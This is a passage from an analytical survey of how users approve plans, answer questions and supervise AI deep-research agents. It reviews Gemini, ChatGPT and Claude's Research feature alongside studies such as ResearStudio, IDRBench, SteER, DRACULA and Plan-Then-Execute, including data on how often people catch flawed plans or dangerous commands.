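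Gemini users approve research steps, while users of LangChain's graph version approved sections of the report. Research steps leave the agent freer to organise its findings. If two steps turn out to cover the same subject, Gemini can combine them in one section, whereas LangChain's program had already assigned each section to a separate writer. But the steps don't show the user how much space each topic will get, or whether the report will end with a recommendation. At its launch, ChatGPT didn't ask for approval of steps or sections, and the user only helped to define the scope.

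None of these plans shows how the agent will divide the work. In Gemini, the model decides this after the user presses the button. Google mentions a planner and "task models" that share information about the state of the task, but doesn't explain what each one reads. The investor who approves one step on reactor technology and another on suppliers can't tell whether the same agent will handle both. If different agents handle them, they may use different definitions of a small reactor, much as the two writers in the cargo-bike example disagreed about the market.

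OpenAI shows more of this division in GPT-6 Pro, a model for ordinary chats. Since October 2026, the model has been able to split a task among several agents that work in parallel. According to OpenAI, users can follow the agents' progress and open each completed task to see what the agent did. That would help a user discover afterward that two agents had used different definitions, but OpenAI doesn't describe any step where the user approves the division beforehand.

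The user also has little say over individual sources. Both products offer a choice of source types, and ChatGPT accepts a list of permitted sites, but the agent picks the pages. In an example from Sridhar and Selvan, an agent looking for the best roller coaster for children may find a page that ranks the ten best roller coasters but doesn't cover whether children can ride them. The agent has to notice that the page answers only part of the question. A user who approved the step "find the best roller coasters for children" had no reason to expect this problem.

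The plan can't show how the work will change during the run, either. Sridhar and Selvan describe a request about athletic scholarships for shot-putters. The agent has found the qualifying standards for the top division of American college sport but not for the second and third, so it should search for those next. This change is sensible, but the same freedom would let an agent follow a less useful lead. Gemini's live display and ChatGPT's activity history help users notice such changes, but only after the agent has made them.

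Approving a plan in either product is therefore mostly a check on scope, as it was for the city official in the road-charging example.

### How often people edit the plan

Gemini's users rarely seem to edit the plan. In the Latent Space interview, the team recalled that nobody did so in early tests, although Gemini already accepted changes through the chat. The team added the "Edit plan" button to draw attention to the option. Most people still just pressed start, which one speaker compared to "I'm Feeling Lucky", the Google button that opens the first search result directly. The team didn't say what percentage of users edit plans, and neither Google nor OpenAI appears to have published a figure.

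A figure would be hard to interpret anyway, because a user might start the research straight away either because the plan is good or because they haven't read it, and both would look the same in the usage data. Google's team chose plans over questions partly for people who don't know what to ask, but these people are also the least likely to notice that something is missing from a plan. The Plan-Then-Execute study directly tested whether people catch errors in a plan when they do read it.

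The team still considered the plan worth showing to people who never edit it, because it helps them understand why they got the report they did. When the team trained a new version of the model, it also compared the number of steps in the plans with the number in earlier versions' plans. A large difference was a sign that something had changed, but it didn't show whether the change was an improvement.

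The live display may have distracted some users from the quality of the research. Sridhar and Selvan report that people tried to get Gemini to read as many websites as possible, and got the number into the thousands. When an agent opens that many pages, many of them may be irrelevant.

### ResearStudio: editing the plan during the run

A good plan can still fail because of something the agent reads later. *ResearStudio* (Yang and Weng, 2025) describes such a case from GAIA, a benchmark of questions with short, exact answers. The agent had to calculate the volume of a container of Freon-12, a refrigerant, at the bottom of the Mariana Trench. It planned to find the temperature and pressure there and use them to work out the density. This plan was sensible, so a user approving it beforehand would have had nothing to correct. But the agent's search returned two temperatures, 1–4°C for the surrounding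 water and 400°C for the hot springs on the trench floor. The agent chose 400°C, and its answer was wrong by orders of magnitude.

ResearStudio, an open-source research agent, lets the user step in at that point. A planner model writes a to-do list in a file named `TODO.md`. An executor model carries out the first unfinished item, and the planner reviews the result and updates the list. For a question about the American economy, the list might be to collect historical GDP data, plot it, and write a summary. The user watches each action and file change on a web page and can pause the run at any time, which stops all calls to the language models. The user can then edit the list, correct the agent's notes or code, run their own commands, and resume. They can also reject a search result or ask the agent to explore it further.

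Yang and Weng argue that a person following the Freon run would have recognised 400°C as absurd, paused the agent, and told it to use 4°C. This is plausible, but nobody did it in the test. The person would have needed to know roughly how cold the deep sea is and be watching at the right moment. Yang and Weng acknowledge that the method depends on the user's expertise and that constant monitoring is tiring. Their GAIA runs took about 20 minutes on average, and a typical complex task had around 25 steps. Google, by contrast, designed Gemini to run unattended. Users can switch off the computer after starting a run and get a notification when the report is ready, so a pause button would not help those who work that way.

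The reported scores don't settle whether intervening helps, because ResearStudio ran without any human involvement in all the tests:

| System | GAIA validation set, all levels | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| ResearStudio | 70.91% | 61.54% |
| A-World | 69.70% | 34.62% |
| OpenAI's deep research | 67.36% | 47.60% |

On GAIA's separate test set, ResearStudio scored 74.09%, compared with 63.12% for A-World, another open-source agent. The results suggest that a system built for human control can also work well alone. They don't support Yang and Weng's stronger claim that collaboration enhances capability, because the tests involved no collaboration. They acknowledge that they haven't measured the benefit of human involvement and plan user studies to compare completion times and error-correction rates.

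The table is an imperfect comparison even of autonomous agents. OpenAI's figure dates from February 2025 and counts one attempt per question. When OpenAI took the consensus of 64 attempts, its agent reached 72.57%. OpenAI also found that GAIA's answers had leaked widely online, and blocked several websites during its test. Yang and Weng don't describe any such precaution. Their paper names o3 as the executor for GAIA in one place and o4-mini in another, so it's hard to judge how much of the lead came from the design rather than the model. GAIA also doesn't test report writing.

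Yang and Weng also compared existing products in 2025. They found that Gemini let users intervene before the research began, and they found no such option in OpenAI's product. ChatGPT now lets users intervene both before and during the run. It still doesn't seem to give them access to the agent's working files, but a user who noticed the wrong temperature could interrupt and type the right one. In practice, the lack of file access may matter only if the progress display leaves out details as small as a temperature.

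This kind of control would be harder to offer over several sub-agents at once. ResearStudio's executor takes one item at a time, so the user has a single sequence of actions to follow. With six sub-agents, the user would have six sequences to follow and might change the plan after some sub-agents had finished. Suppose the investor decides halfway through a run that "small" should mean reactors below a certain output. A sub-agent that has already listed the suppliers may have included companies that only serve larger reactors, and the agent would have to repeat that part of the research or mix findings based on two definitions.

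## IDRBench: at which stage a user's answers improve the report

ResearStudio let users step in at any point in a run, but Yang and Weng tested it without any users. *IDRBench* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured what a user's answers add by running the same research tasks with and without questions to the user. A smaller test varied the stage at which the agent could ask. Questions during planning helped more than questions at any other single stage. But a language model played the user in nearly all the runs, and reports scored higher for being similar to one particular report.

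### Shortened requests and a simulated user

The 100 tasks come from DeepResearch Bench, half in Chinese and half in English, and each pairs a request with a report. Many of the original requests are so detailed that an agent has little left to ask. Feng and colleagues therefore had a language model shorten each request by 10% to 90% and kept the original report as the target.

In one original request, the user wanted the characters of the Japanese franchise Saint Seiya grouped by class of armour, with each one's power level, signature techniques, main story arcs and fate. The shortened request is for an overview of the armour classes and their representative characters. An agent given this version would have to ask, or guess correctly, to know that the user cares about power levels.

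The agents run on LangChain's redesigned pipeline. They have one turn to question the user during planning, three during research and one before writing, and may ask one or two questions per turn. They can skip any turn. Before each one, a model weighs the likely benefit of asking against the interruption.

GPT-5.1 plays the user. It has the target report and instructions to steer the agent towards a report as similar to the target as possible, without mentioning that the target exists. Each answer must stay under 50 words. In one example from the instructions, an agent asks whether to cover upfront infrastructure costs or the total cost of ownership. The recommended answer rejects both options and asks for a practical comparison of ways to speed up computation on graphics processors, whereas a real user might just have picked one of the two.

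A simulated user who can see the target could also reveal its contents, so Feng and colleagues checked whether the answers did this. In the English tasks, the longest passage that an answer shared with the target averaged fewer than five words. GPT-5.5 classified 97.91% of all answers as statements of preference and the other 2.09% as revealing content such as a conclusion or a figure. They also gave the simulated user only a summary of the target, 10–20% of its length. The scores of the three models tested this way fell by 0.1 to 1.2 points, so the gains don't seem to depend on copying details.

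### What the questions gained and what they cost

The score is the average of five measures on a scale of 0 to 100. One compares the overall meaning of the two reports. Three count how many sentences, paragraphs and longer chunks in each report have a close match in the other. For the fifth, GPT-4.1 checks how well the report covers the aspects in the original, unshortened request, relative to the target.

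The average score rose by 6.39 points (95% confidence interval 5.09 to 7.82) when models could ask the user questions. All five measures rose for every model.

| Model | Score without questions | Score with questions | Gain | Turns used, of 5 | Model cost per report, without and with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.59 | 78.97 | 3.37 | 1.32 | $0.473, $0.586 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 75.51 | 80.47 | 4.96 | 1.93 | $0.987, $2.220 |
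| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.35 | 78.64 | 5.29 | 2.70 | $0.146, $0.185 |
| Qwen3-235B | 63.96 | 69.67 | 5.71 | 3.10 | $0.139, $0.133 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 73.45 | 79.89 | 6.43 | 3.41 | $0.393, $0.752 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 67.55 | 75.52 | 7.97 | 1.08 | $0.192, $0.275 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 54.81 | 65.78 | 10.96 | 4.62 | $0.021, $0.026 |

Models with low scores generally gained more, probably because they had more room to improve. All seven models date from 2025, so stronger current models might gain less. Models that asked more often did not reliably gain more. Grok gained almost 8 points with about one turn per report, while Qwen used three and gained less than 6.

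Interaction added little to the cost of a report for most models, but it more than doubled Claude's. The messages were too short to account for this, since Claude's questions averaged about 260 tokens and the answers about 115. Most of the extra dollar or so per report probably went on deciding whether to ask and on the research that followed the answers. The added waiting time is unknown because the simulated user replies at once.

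Asking questions usually raised the score, but not always. Across 700 pairs of runs (seven models on 100 tasks), the score was higher with questions in 74.4% of pairs, within half a point in 5.7%, and lower in 19.9%. With questions, Llama did worse on 6 of the 100 tasks and Qwen on 31. Feng and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends on what an agent asks and how it uses the reply.

The 19.9% doesn't measure how often answers do harm, though. An agent that runs twice on the same request will search differently and write a different report, even if nobody answers any questions. Feng and colleagues state that their confidence interval covers variation between tasks but not between repeated runs. Some of the losses and gains must therefore be due to chance. Chance alone would not produce nearly four times as many gains as losses, so the average benefit is much better established than the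 rate of harm.

### Early questions and late ones

For the test of timing, Feng and colleagues used 30 of the tasks and two models that ask many questions.

| When the agent could ask | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 73.71 | 53.49 |
| Planning only (1 turn) | 75.78 | 62.31 |
| Research only (up to 3 turns) | 75.27 | 57.69 |
| Before writing only (1 turn) | 74.26 | 55.18 |
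| All stages (up to 5 turns) | 78.39 | 63.23 |

Planning and the moment before writing are the clearest stages to compare because each allows one turn. Asking the user during planning raised Gemini's score by 2.07 points and Llama's by 8.82, while asking just before writing raised them by 0.55 and 1.69. This makes sense because an answer during planning can change what the agent looks for, whereas an answer just before writing can mainly change how the agent presents what it has already found.

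The unequal budgets make the other comparisons harder to interpret. Questions during research improved the report less than questions during planning, even though research allowed up to three turns and planning only one. This suggests that a question during planning is worth more. But the advantage of using all the stages might come from spreading the questions out or from having five turns. No agent could ask five times during planning, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Planning alone produced about 90% of the gain from all stages together for Llama but about 44% for Gemini, so later questions may help some models more than others.

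Small differences in the table also deserve little weight. Feng and colleagues report two scores each for Grok (72.89 and 74.68) and GPT-5.1 (76.96 and 75.98) on these 30 tasks, with what appears to be the same set-up. If repeated runs differ by one or two points, Gemini's half-point advantage for planning over research means nothing, while Llama's 4.6-point advantage is probably real.

Late answers may also help less because agents fail to act on them. *SteerSearch* (2026) calls one such failure answer-target anchoring, in which a search agent keeps pursuing its original target after the user has redirected it. It proposes training models on searches that a user interrupts with new instructions, so that the models learn to change the target while keeping the evidence already gathered. If that works, the advantage of early questions could shrink.

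### What a higher score means

A higher IDRBench score means that a report is closer to one intended report, not that it is more accurate. Feng and colleagues say they don't assess facts, citations or source quality. The intended reports are presumably the reference reports of DeepResearch Bench, which an early version of Gemini Deep Research wrote. If so, the simulated user's wishes come from a research agent's output.

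For the strongest models, much of the gain came from resembling the target more closely rather than covering more of the request. Asking questions raised GPT-5.1's score for covering the aspects in the original request only from 95.61 to 96.79, but raised its score for matching chunks of the target from 82.30 to 88.08. Llama did improve considerably on the requested aspects, from 53.06 to 66.53.

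Shortening the requests also increases the benefit of asking, because the user's answers can restore the missing details. A user who types the full Saint Seiya request has already explained what to include for each character. Feng and colleagues don't report how the agents performed on the full requests, so their experiment doesn't show how much questions improve the report when the user has already explained the task well.

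A small test with people gives some support to the simulated answers. Two human users answered Gemini's questions on 10 tasks without seeing the simulated replies. The average score was 71.25 without feedback, 76.76 with human answers and 78.42 with simulated ones, so the human answers achieved about three-quarters of the simulated gain. Feng and colleagues don't mention whether the two users had read the target reports. If they had, they knew more than a real user, who can't read the report before requesting it.

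Approving a plan requires users to notice unprompted what is missing or wrong in it, whereas answering questions only requires them to know their own preferences. The Plan-Then-Execute study tests whether users notice such problems. IDRBench supports consulting the user early, but it is not evidence that an approval checkpoint would produce the same gain.

### SteER: when a pause is worth it

The agents in IDRBench rely on a model's judgement to decide whether to interrupt the user. SteER, the system presented in *An Interactive Paradigm for Deep Research* (Ai, Bursztyn and colleagues, 2026), uses a formula instead. It builds a tree of research directions. At each branching point it proposes several ways to continue, and it can either follow them all or pause and let the user choose among them. The user can also add directions.

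SteER pauses when the expected gain exceeds the cost of interrupting. It first estimates which directions the user would drop, namely those that look clearly worse than the best one. For each of these, it takes the cost of carrying out the research and subtracts the value the research would have had:

gain from pausing = sum over dropped directions of (research cost − value).

The cost of interrupting rises with each pause:

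cost of pausing = C₀ × (1 + earlier pauses in this direction / pauses the user will tolerate there).

C₀ is a setting for how much the user dislikes interruptions in general. With C₀ at 0.7 and no earlier pauses, the penalty for a pause is 0.7. In the main experiments, the tolerance is three pauses per run, divided evenly among the main directions. With three directions, each has a tolerance of one, so the penalty for a second pause in the same direction is 0.7 × (1 + 1/1) = 1.4.

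The research cost of a direction rises with the number of nodes in its part of the tree, counting the direction itself. In a tree three levels deep that branches three ways, each main direction has 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 nodes, which Ai and colleagues convert to a cost of 13/14, or 0.93. A direction one level down has 4 nodes and a cost of 4/5, or 0.80. A direction at the bottom has one node and a cost of 1/2, or 0.50.

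Suppose SteER proposes a history of road charging to the city official, gives it a value of 0.2, and predicts that the official will drop it. If the history is a main direction, the gain from pausing is 0.93 − 0.20 = 0.73, just above the cost of 0.7, so SteER asks. If it is one level down, the gain is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, so SteER continues without asking. The formula favours early pauses because they can save more work, but this preference is a design assumption rather than a finding about users.

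The formula also leaves out an important benefit of asking. It counts the work saved when the user drops a direction but gives no value to a direction the user might add. SteER is therefore no more likely to pause if the official would use the pause to bring up enforcement costs.

Ai and colleagues tested SteER on 200 requests, each paired with at least one invented persona. A persona consists of a description of a user and five to eight aspects that this user wants the report to cover. SteER started with one sentence of the description and got the rest from a simulated user. With C₀ at 0.7, its reports scored 85.70 out of 100 for covering the aspects. GPT Researcher scored 79.48 with the full persona and 66.63 with only the request.

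The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of asking the user, because SteER also explores topics differently from GPT Researcher. The simulated user also had the same list of aspects that the judge used for scoring. Varying C₀ within SteER gives better evidence. Coverage generally fell as pauses became rarer, though it reached a local peak at C₀ = 0.7. SteER paused fewer than three times per run on average when C₀ was 0.4 or higher, and far more often when a language model, rather than the formula, decided whether to pause.

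Twelve graduate students, judging on behalf of an assigned persona, made 58 comparisons between a SteER report and one from another system. They preferred SteER's coverage of the persona's interests in about 86–90% of them. But the students judged only finished reports and never answered the agent's questions. Their ratings also correlated only weakly to moderately with those of the model judge (r = 0.34), so the exact scores should be treated with caution. The simulated user answers every question and never contradicts itself, but Ai and colleagues acknowledge that real users may give vague or conflicting answers, or leave.

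A related system settles more before the research begins. *Personalized Deep Research Query Refinement with Graph-Scaffolded Evidence Grounding* (2026) trains a model to choose repeatedly between looking up existing information about the user, asking the user a question, and stopping. If the system already has the size of the city on file, the official might not have to explain it again.

### DRACULA: what researchers chose when offered options

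Unlike IDRBench and SteER, *DRACULA* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) had people choose what the agent should do during its work. The study recruited 20 computer scientists and kept the data of 19, dropping one who had reused the same explanations. Over five weeks and about 450 hours, the participants picked questions that interested them from those submitted to a real research agent. For each question, the system proposed eight actions, such as adding a section on datasets or explaining concepts with analogies. Participants ticked the actions they wanted and gave reasons. The agent then wrote the report, and they judged how well it had carried out each chosen action.

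This produced 8,103 decisions to accept or reject an action and 5,230 judgements of the results. Participants accepted roughly two-thirds of the proposed actions and judged the results of only those. They were more often satisfied with how the agent carried out an action than with what it had proposed. They most often rejected an action because it narrowed the scope too much. One participant turned down a focus on a particular kind of test because they wanted to "keep the search broad". Participants accepted about 80% of the proposed summaries of key findings but fewer than half of the proposed links to other fields.

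These choices were hard to predict. Balepur and colleagues measured predictions with an F1 score, on which 1 is perfect and random guessing scored about 0.50. GPT-5 reached 0.614 with examples from all the participants and 0.683 with the person's own past choices. Rules that participants wrote about their ideal research agent gave a score of only 0.603. People's past choices from a list apparently predict their later choices better than their own general descriptions of what they want.

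Even the participants' own later choices did not predict their earlier ones very well. Five months later, 18 of them chose again for four of their earlier questions. Their new choices predicted the old ones with an F1 score of 0.672, about as well as GPT-5 had on the same questions (0.664). Individual scores ranged from 0.434 to 0.945. Some of the changes had good reasons. One participant had originally wanted a report on fall detection to begin with definitions, because that suited its intended audience. Later, thinking of themselves as the reader, the participant rejected the definitions because they "already know what a fall is". A system that relied on the old choice would have been wrong, but it could have corrected the error by asking who the report was for.

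Past choices still helped generate better proposals. In a follow-up with new questions, participants accepted 85.7% of the actions based on their earlier choices, 81.7% of those based only on the question, 74.1% of those based on their written rules and 68.2% of those based on research papers they had selected. Earlier choices had a small advantage over the question alone, which suggests that many useful actions don't require much knowledge of the user.

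Ticking actions resembles approving a plan more than answering questions does, because the user sees concrete proposals before the agent writes anything. But Balepur and colleagues didn't compare the reports with others written without the participants' choices, so they can't tell how much those choices improved the reports. The participants were also specialists deciding what they wanted to read, and a proposal could suit them even if it was based on a false assumption about the subject.

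## The Plan-Then-Execute study: whether people catch a flawed plan

Participants in DRACULA chose what they wanted an agent to do, but the study didn't test whether they would notice a mistake in its proposals. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people saw a mix of correct and flawed plans. About half of them could edit the plans, and everyone reported whether they trusted them. People trusted the flawed plans about as often as the correct ones. Editing helped a few people repair one bad plan, but it made the good plans slightly worse on average.

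The study used everyday errands rather than research tasks, but it directly tested the people who approve the plans. None of the research agents' developers have done this for their own approval steps.

### Six errands and four conditions

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, with a LangChain program that writes a complete plan before carrying it out. Each plan had numbered main steps with sub-steps. During execution, the agent turned each main step into one action in a simulated environment, such as buying currency or booking a flight. If a main step contained two actions, the agent would probably miss one. Participants learned this rule in a tutorial and could reopen the instructions at any time.

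The experiment crossed two ways of planning with two ways of executing. 121 participants could add, delete, rewrite and split steps in the plan, while the other 127 had to accept it as it was. About half of each group supervised the execution and could approve each action, comment on it, or replace it with their own. The others let the agent finish without them.

The participants were crowd workers from the recruitment site Prolific. They earned £8.10 an hour, plus five pence for every high-quality plan and every correct result.

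He and colleagues rated the plans on a five-point scale:

- **1:** the plan doesn't cover the task's requirements.
- **2:** it covers them but breaks the format rule, for example by putting two actions in one main step.
- **3:** at least one step would lead to the wrong action.
- **4:** the actions are right, but some details are missing or wrong.
- **5:** the plan covers everything and gives all the necessary details.

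| Task | Fault in the agent's plan | Original quality | Quality after editing (automatic execution, supervised execution) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Two currency transactions | Both in one main step | 2.0 | 2.3, 2.4 |
| 2. Credit card repayment | No step to look up the full card number | 3.0 | 2.9, 2.9 |
| 3. Television repair | A last step that matches none of the agent's tools | 3.0 | 2.7, 2.9 |
| 4. Weekday alarms | None | 5.0 | 4.3, 4.8 |
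| 5. Return flight | None | 5.0 | 4.6, 4.8 |
| 6. Trip to Japan | None | 5.0 | 4.7, 4.6 |

### What editing repaired and what it damaged

In task 1, the user wants to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The agent's plan included both transactions but put them under the same main step, so the agent bought the euros and never sold the dollars. Splitting the step in two would have fixed this, and the editor had a button for doing so. Only about 14 of the 121 people who could edit the plan got the correct result.

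Task 4 went the other way. The user wants an alarm at 7:30 every weekday morning, except that Thursday's should ring at eight in the evening. The plan was already correct, and editing could only leave it alone or spoil it. Quality fell, and so did the share of correct results:

| Task | No involvement | Supervised execution only | Edited plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
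| 2 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| 3 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| 4 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| 5 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| 6 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The improvement in task 1 and the decline in task 4 were both statistically significant. Across all six tasks, editing lowered the average quality of the plans from 3.8 to 3.6 or 3.7, but it had no consistent effect on the results. The Plan-Then-Execute study excluded four people who had each produced more than three low-quality plans, so editing may have lowered plan quality slightly more in the full sample.

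Of the 121 participants who could edit the plans, 104 changed at least one. They deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split steps 126 times. Some participants found the plans too detailed, which may explain the many deletions. Deleting a step also removed its sub-steps, which could contain details the agent needed.

The two editing groups used the same tools, so the half-point difference between their versions of the alarm plan is odd. It could be chance, or people who had supervised earlier tasks may have seen how the agent turns steps into actions and become more careful about changing the steps.

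Supervising the execution helped most in task 6. The plan for the trip was correct, but the agent then tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. As in ResearStudio's Freon example, the mistake appeared only after the plan was finished. Supervision raised the success rate from 6% to 23% with the original plan, and from 3% to 22% with an edited one. More than three-quarters of the supervisors still didn't get the right trip, even though they could correct each action.

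### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches whether the thing deserves it. For each plan, participants answered yes or no to whether they trusted that carrying it out would produce a correct outcome. He and colleagues scored the answer as follows:

calibrated trust = 1 if the person trusts a plan rated 5, or distrusts a plan rated below 5; otherwise 0.

Someone who trusted all six original plans would be right about three of them and score an average of 0.50. The four groups averaged 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50. Editing made no difference overall, but it significantly lowered calibrated trust in the alarm task.

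The results for individual tasks rule out guessing as the explanation for the average of 0.50. The task averages imply that participants who couldn't edit the plans trusted about 87% of the correct plans and the same share of the flawed ones. All three flawed plans were for tasks that people in a pilot study had considered riskier, including both of the financial tasks. If the higher risk made participants more cautious, the caution didn't help them identify the flawed plans.

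Plan-Then-Execute concludes that plausible plans misled people. The plans were orderly and detailed and mentioned most of what the user had requested. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

However, the measure has a weakness. The question was about the outcome, but the score depends on the plan's quality, which often did not match the outcome. The flawed credit card plan produced the right result 78% of the time when nobody intervened, so trusting it was fairly reasonable. The correct travel plan succeeded only 6% of the time, yet trusting it counted as calibrated. Task 1 avoids this problem because the original plan never worked. Even there, 89% of the people who neither edited nor supervised trusted it.

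Participants who edited plans also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and they were less confident in the plans. The calibrated trust scores suggest that this loss of confidence wasn't mainly in the bad plans, where it would have been useful.

### Why the plan still mattered

The plan mattered, even though people were bad at checking it. Across all conditions, the agent got the right result with 1.8% of the plans rated 1 or 2, 59% of those rated 3 or 4, and 66.7% of those rated 5.

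The large jump comes mostly from one task. Only the currency plan started below 3, so it must account for most of the low-quality plans, and its flaw made success impossible. The difference between mediocre and perfect plans was less than eight percentage points, and those plans were for different tasks. The data therefore show that a fatal flaw in a plan usually ruins the result, but provide much less evidence about the value of improving a decent plan.

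Even when the plan was perfect, execution failed about a third of the time, mostly because of two kinds of error that approving the plan could not have prevented. In nearly half of these failures, the agent got the details of an action wrong, such as choosing the wrong itinerary. In almost as many, it could not produce a valid action at all.

### From errands to research plans

The exact percentages probably don't carry over to research agents. GPT-3.5-turbo was already old when the study appeared, and a current agent could easily make two transactions in one step. The participants were also checking someone else's errands for a small bonus. A city official who asks for a report on road charging has more reason to read the plan carefully, because they know why they want the report and will be affected by the result.

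But the official's task is harder in another way, because the study's participants could find everything they needed to spot the faults in the task, the tutorial or the list of the agent's tools. In task 1, the plan included both transactions, so participants had to remember how the agent would treat a step as well as compare the plan with the request. Users of Gemini and ChatGPT don't get a comparable explanation of how the agent will divide the steps. And if a plan omits an important topic, the user may need to know the subject already to notice.

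*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this situation. The researchers observed 20 professionals at a large technology company, including data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers. Without AI help, they had to improve an AI-written plan for a data analysis and then criticise a finished analysis. The researchers had planted faults in both documents.

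More than half the participants caught most of the faults that were visible in the text. For example, 70% objected to excluding non-users from an analysis of who had adopted Microsoft's Copilot. Almost nobody caught faults that required checking a claim against the evidence. The finished analysis reported correlations close to zero, one of them −0.005, but discussed what a negative correlation would mean. None of the 20 participants pointed out that there was hardly any correlation to explain.

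When approving a research plan, a user can't check claims against the evidence, because the agent hasn't gathered most of it yet.

Expertise helped people catch flaws, but not reliably. In the main task, the same professionals used an AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The data didn't record who had left, so they had to create a substitute for that record. By default, the agent built the substitute from the same information it then used to make the predictions, which produced high but meaningless accuracy. Of the 15 participants who got as far as a trained model, 11 submitted one with this fault without noticing it, including four who counted as experts in data science.

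The experts who did best explored the data, broke the problem into parts and told the agent which method to use, rather than only inspecting what it gave them. Ma and colleagues summarise the contrast as "experts decide, novices approve". Two participants had agents check the agents' own work, somewhat as LongCat-DeepResearch uses models to review its plans, but neither participant found the fault. One novice kept reading but admitted that they couldn't really spot problems.

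These findings are tentative because the study had only 20 participants, all from one company, who rated their own expertise and had only 30 minutes for the main task. The five participants who took an active part in planning, by exploring and decomposing the problem, completed an average of 18% of the required work, compared with 82% for the nine who pasted the task description into the agent. The first group's work scored higher for validity (65% against 51%), but with groups this small the difference could be due to chance.

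### Researchers planning with an agent

In *Cocoa*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) studied researchers working on their own projects. Cocoa is a document editor in which an agent proposes a plan for a research task, such as finding and comparing papers. The user can edit the steps and assign each one to themselves or to the agent. They can also run one step, correct its output, and change the rest of the plan before continuing.

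Sixteen doctoral and postdoctoral researchers tried Cocoa and an ordinary chat interface to the same agent, using open questions from their own project documents. In Cocoa, they completed 86 steps, of which they edited 28 (about a third) and reassigned 15. They also added 12 steps and deleted 4. They accepted most of the agent's steps unchanged but made far more changes than Gemini's users seem to, perhaps because they knew their projects well and had a researcher watching them.

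The researchers' median rating for how easily they could steer the agent rose from 3 out of 5 with chat to 4 with Cocoa, but their median rating for the usefulness of the results was 3.5 with both. The comparison can't isolate the benefit of approving a plan, because the chat version had no plan to edit and Cocoa also let people intervene throughout the work.

Some of the most useful changes came after the agent had started. One participant reran a paper search to cover the publications they preferred, then updated the plan with the new results. Others checked the list of papers before letting the agent continue, so that an early mistake wouldn't affect the later steps. This fits the errand study, where people could correct the choice of itinerary only after seeing it.

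*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes another agent with an editable plan. It hypothesizes similar benefits from planning with users, who may know how a task should be done and, in some fields, may plan better than the agent.

The Cocoa experiment had no planted flaws, so an unedited step could be a good step or an overlooked error, as with Gemini's plans. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), reviewers rate 32 one-page research proposals, 8 written by experts and 24 by AI, without knowing which are which. Such ratings can show whose proposals reviewers prefer, but not how well experts check a research plan. To measure that, researchers would have to remove an essential question from a plan or insert a false assumption, then count how many experts notice.

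### Whether approval becomes routine

The best published figures on routine approval come from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of requests for permission to carry out individual actions, but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

People who read every request carefully could still approve 97% of them, since most are probably for harmless commands. To find out what people miss, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request during each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

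Repetition therefore seems to make people less careful, but it explains only part of the problem, because about five out of six testers approved the dangerous command even near the beginning. They were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the figures to justify replacing most of these requests with an automatic check, so it has an interest in showing that human approval works badly.

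The 39% rejection rate suggests that people take plans more seriously than individual requests. Plans appear much less often and are a natural place to change direction. But the rate doesn't measure how well users find flaws, because someone may reject a plan after changing their mind or because they want a smaller task, and Anthropic doesn't report how many of the approved plans were faulty. Programmers also often know the code a plan would change, whereas people often request a research report because they don't know the subject.

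A research agent that asks for approval once per run should avoid most of the fatigue that builds up over 50 requests, but that alone won't make the approval reliable. Participants in the errand study saw only six plans each, and most still trusted the currency plan that could not work.

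## Anthropic's Research feature: parallel searching under one orchestrator

Participants in the Plan-Then-Execute study could read a plan before the agent carried it out. Claude's Research feature, which Anthropic announced in *Claude takes research to new places* (2025), starts work without asking the user to approve one. An orchestrator plans the research, gives parts of it to sub-agents that search in parallel, and writes the answer itself. The answer therefore depends heavily on the instructions the orchestrator gives its sub-agents.

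### From question to cited answer

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) uses a question about AI agent companies as its example. The orchestrator first plans its approach and saves the plan to a memory outside its context window, because the system truncates any context beyond 200,000 tokens and the orchestrator needs the plan until the end of the run.

The orchestrator then creates sub-agents, usually three to five at once, each with its own context window. Each sub-agent searches, evaluates the results, adjusts its next query, and returns condensed findings, in this case a list of companies. The orchestrator combines the lists and decides whether they are sufficient. If not, it can create more sub-agents or change its strategy. LangChain's July 2025 redesign also combines parallel searching with a single writer.

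Once the orchestrator has written the report, a separate citation agent compares it with the collected documents and finds the passages to cite. Anthropic says this ensures that every claim has a proper source, but doesn't explain what the agent does with a sentence that no document supports.

The orchestrator saves the plan for its own use, and Anthropic's description includes no step where the user approves it. The current product seems to work the same way. According to the help page *Use research on Claude*, the user turns on Research and asks a question, and Claude begins. Users can word the question carefully, but they don't get a list of topics to correct.

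### What a good assignment contains

A sub-agent can't see the user's conversation or the other sub-agents' work, so its assignment has to include whatever it needs from them. Anthropic at first let the orchestrator write short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent then investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

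Sub-agents that run on the same model and receive the same vague instructions are likely to interpret them similarly and write similar queries, which would explain the duplication. A single agent would have its earlier searches in its context and could search for something else.

Anthropic now wants each assignment to have four parts. For the semiconductor request, one assignment might look like this (the wording is invented):

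- **Objective:** find out which types of chip are in short supply in 2025, and why.
- **Output format:** a table with the type of chip, the cause, the date of the evidence and the source.
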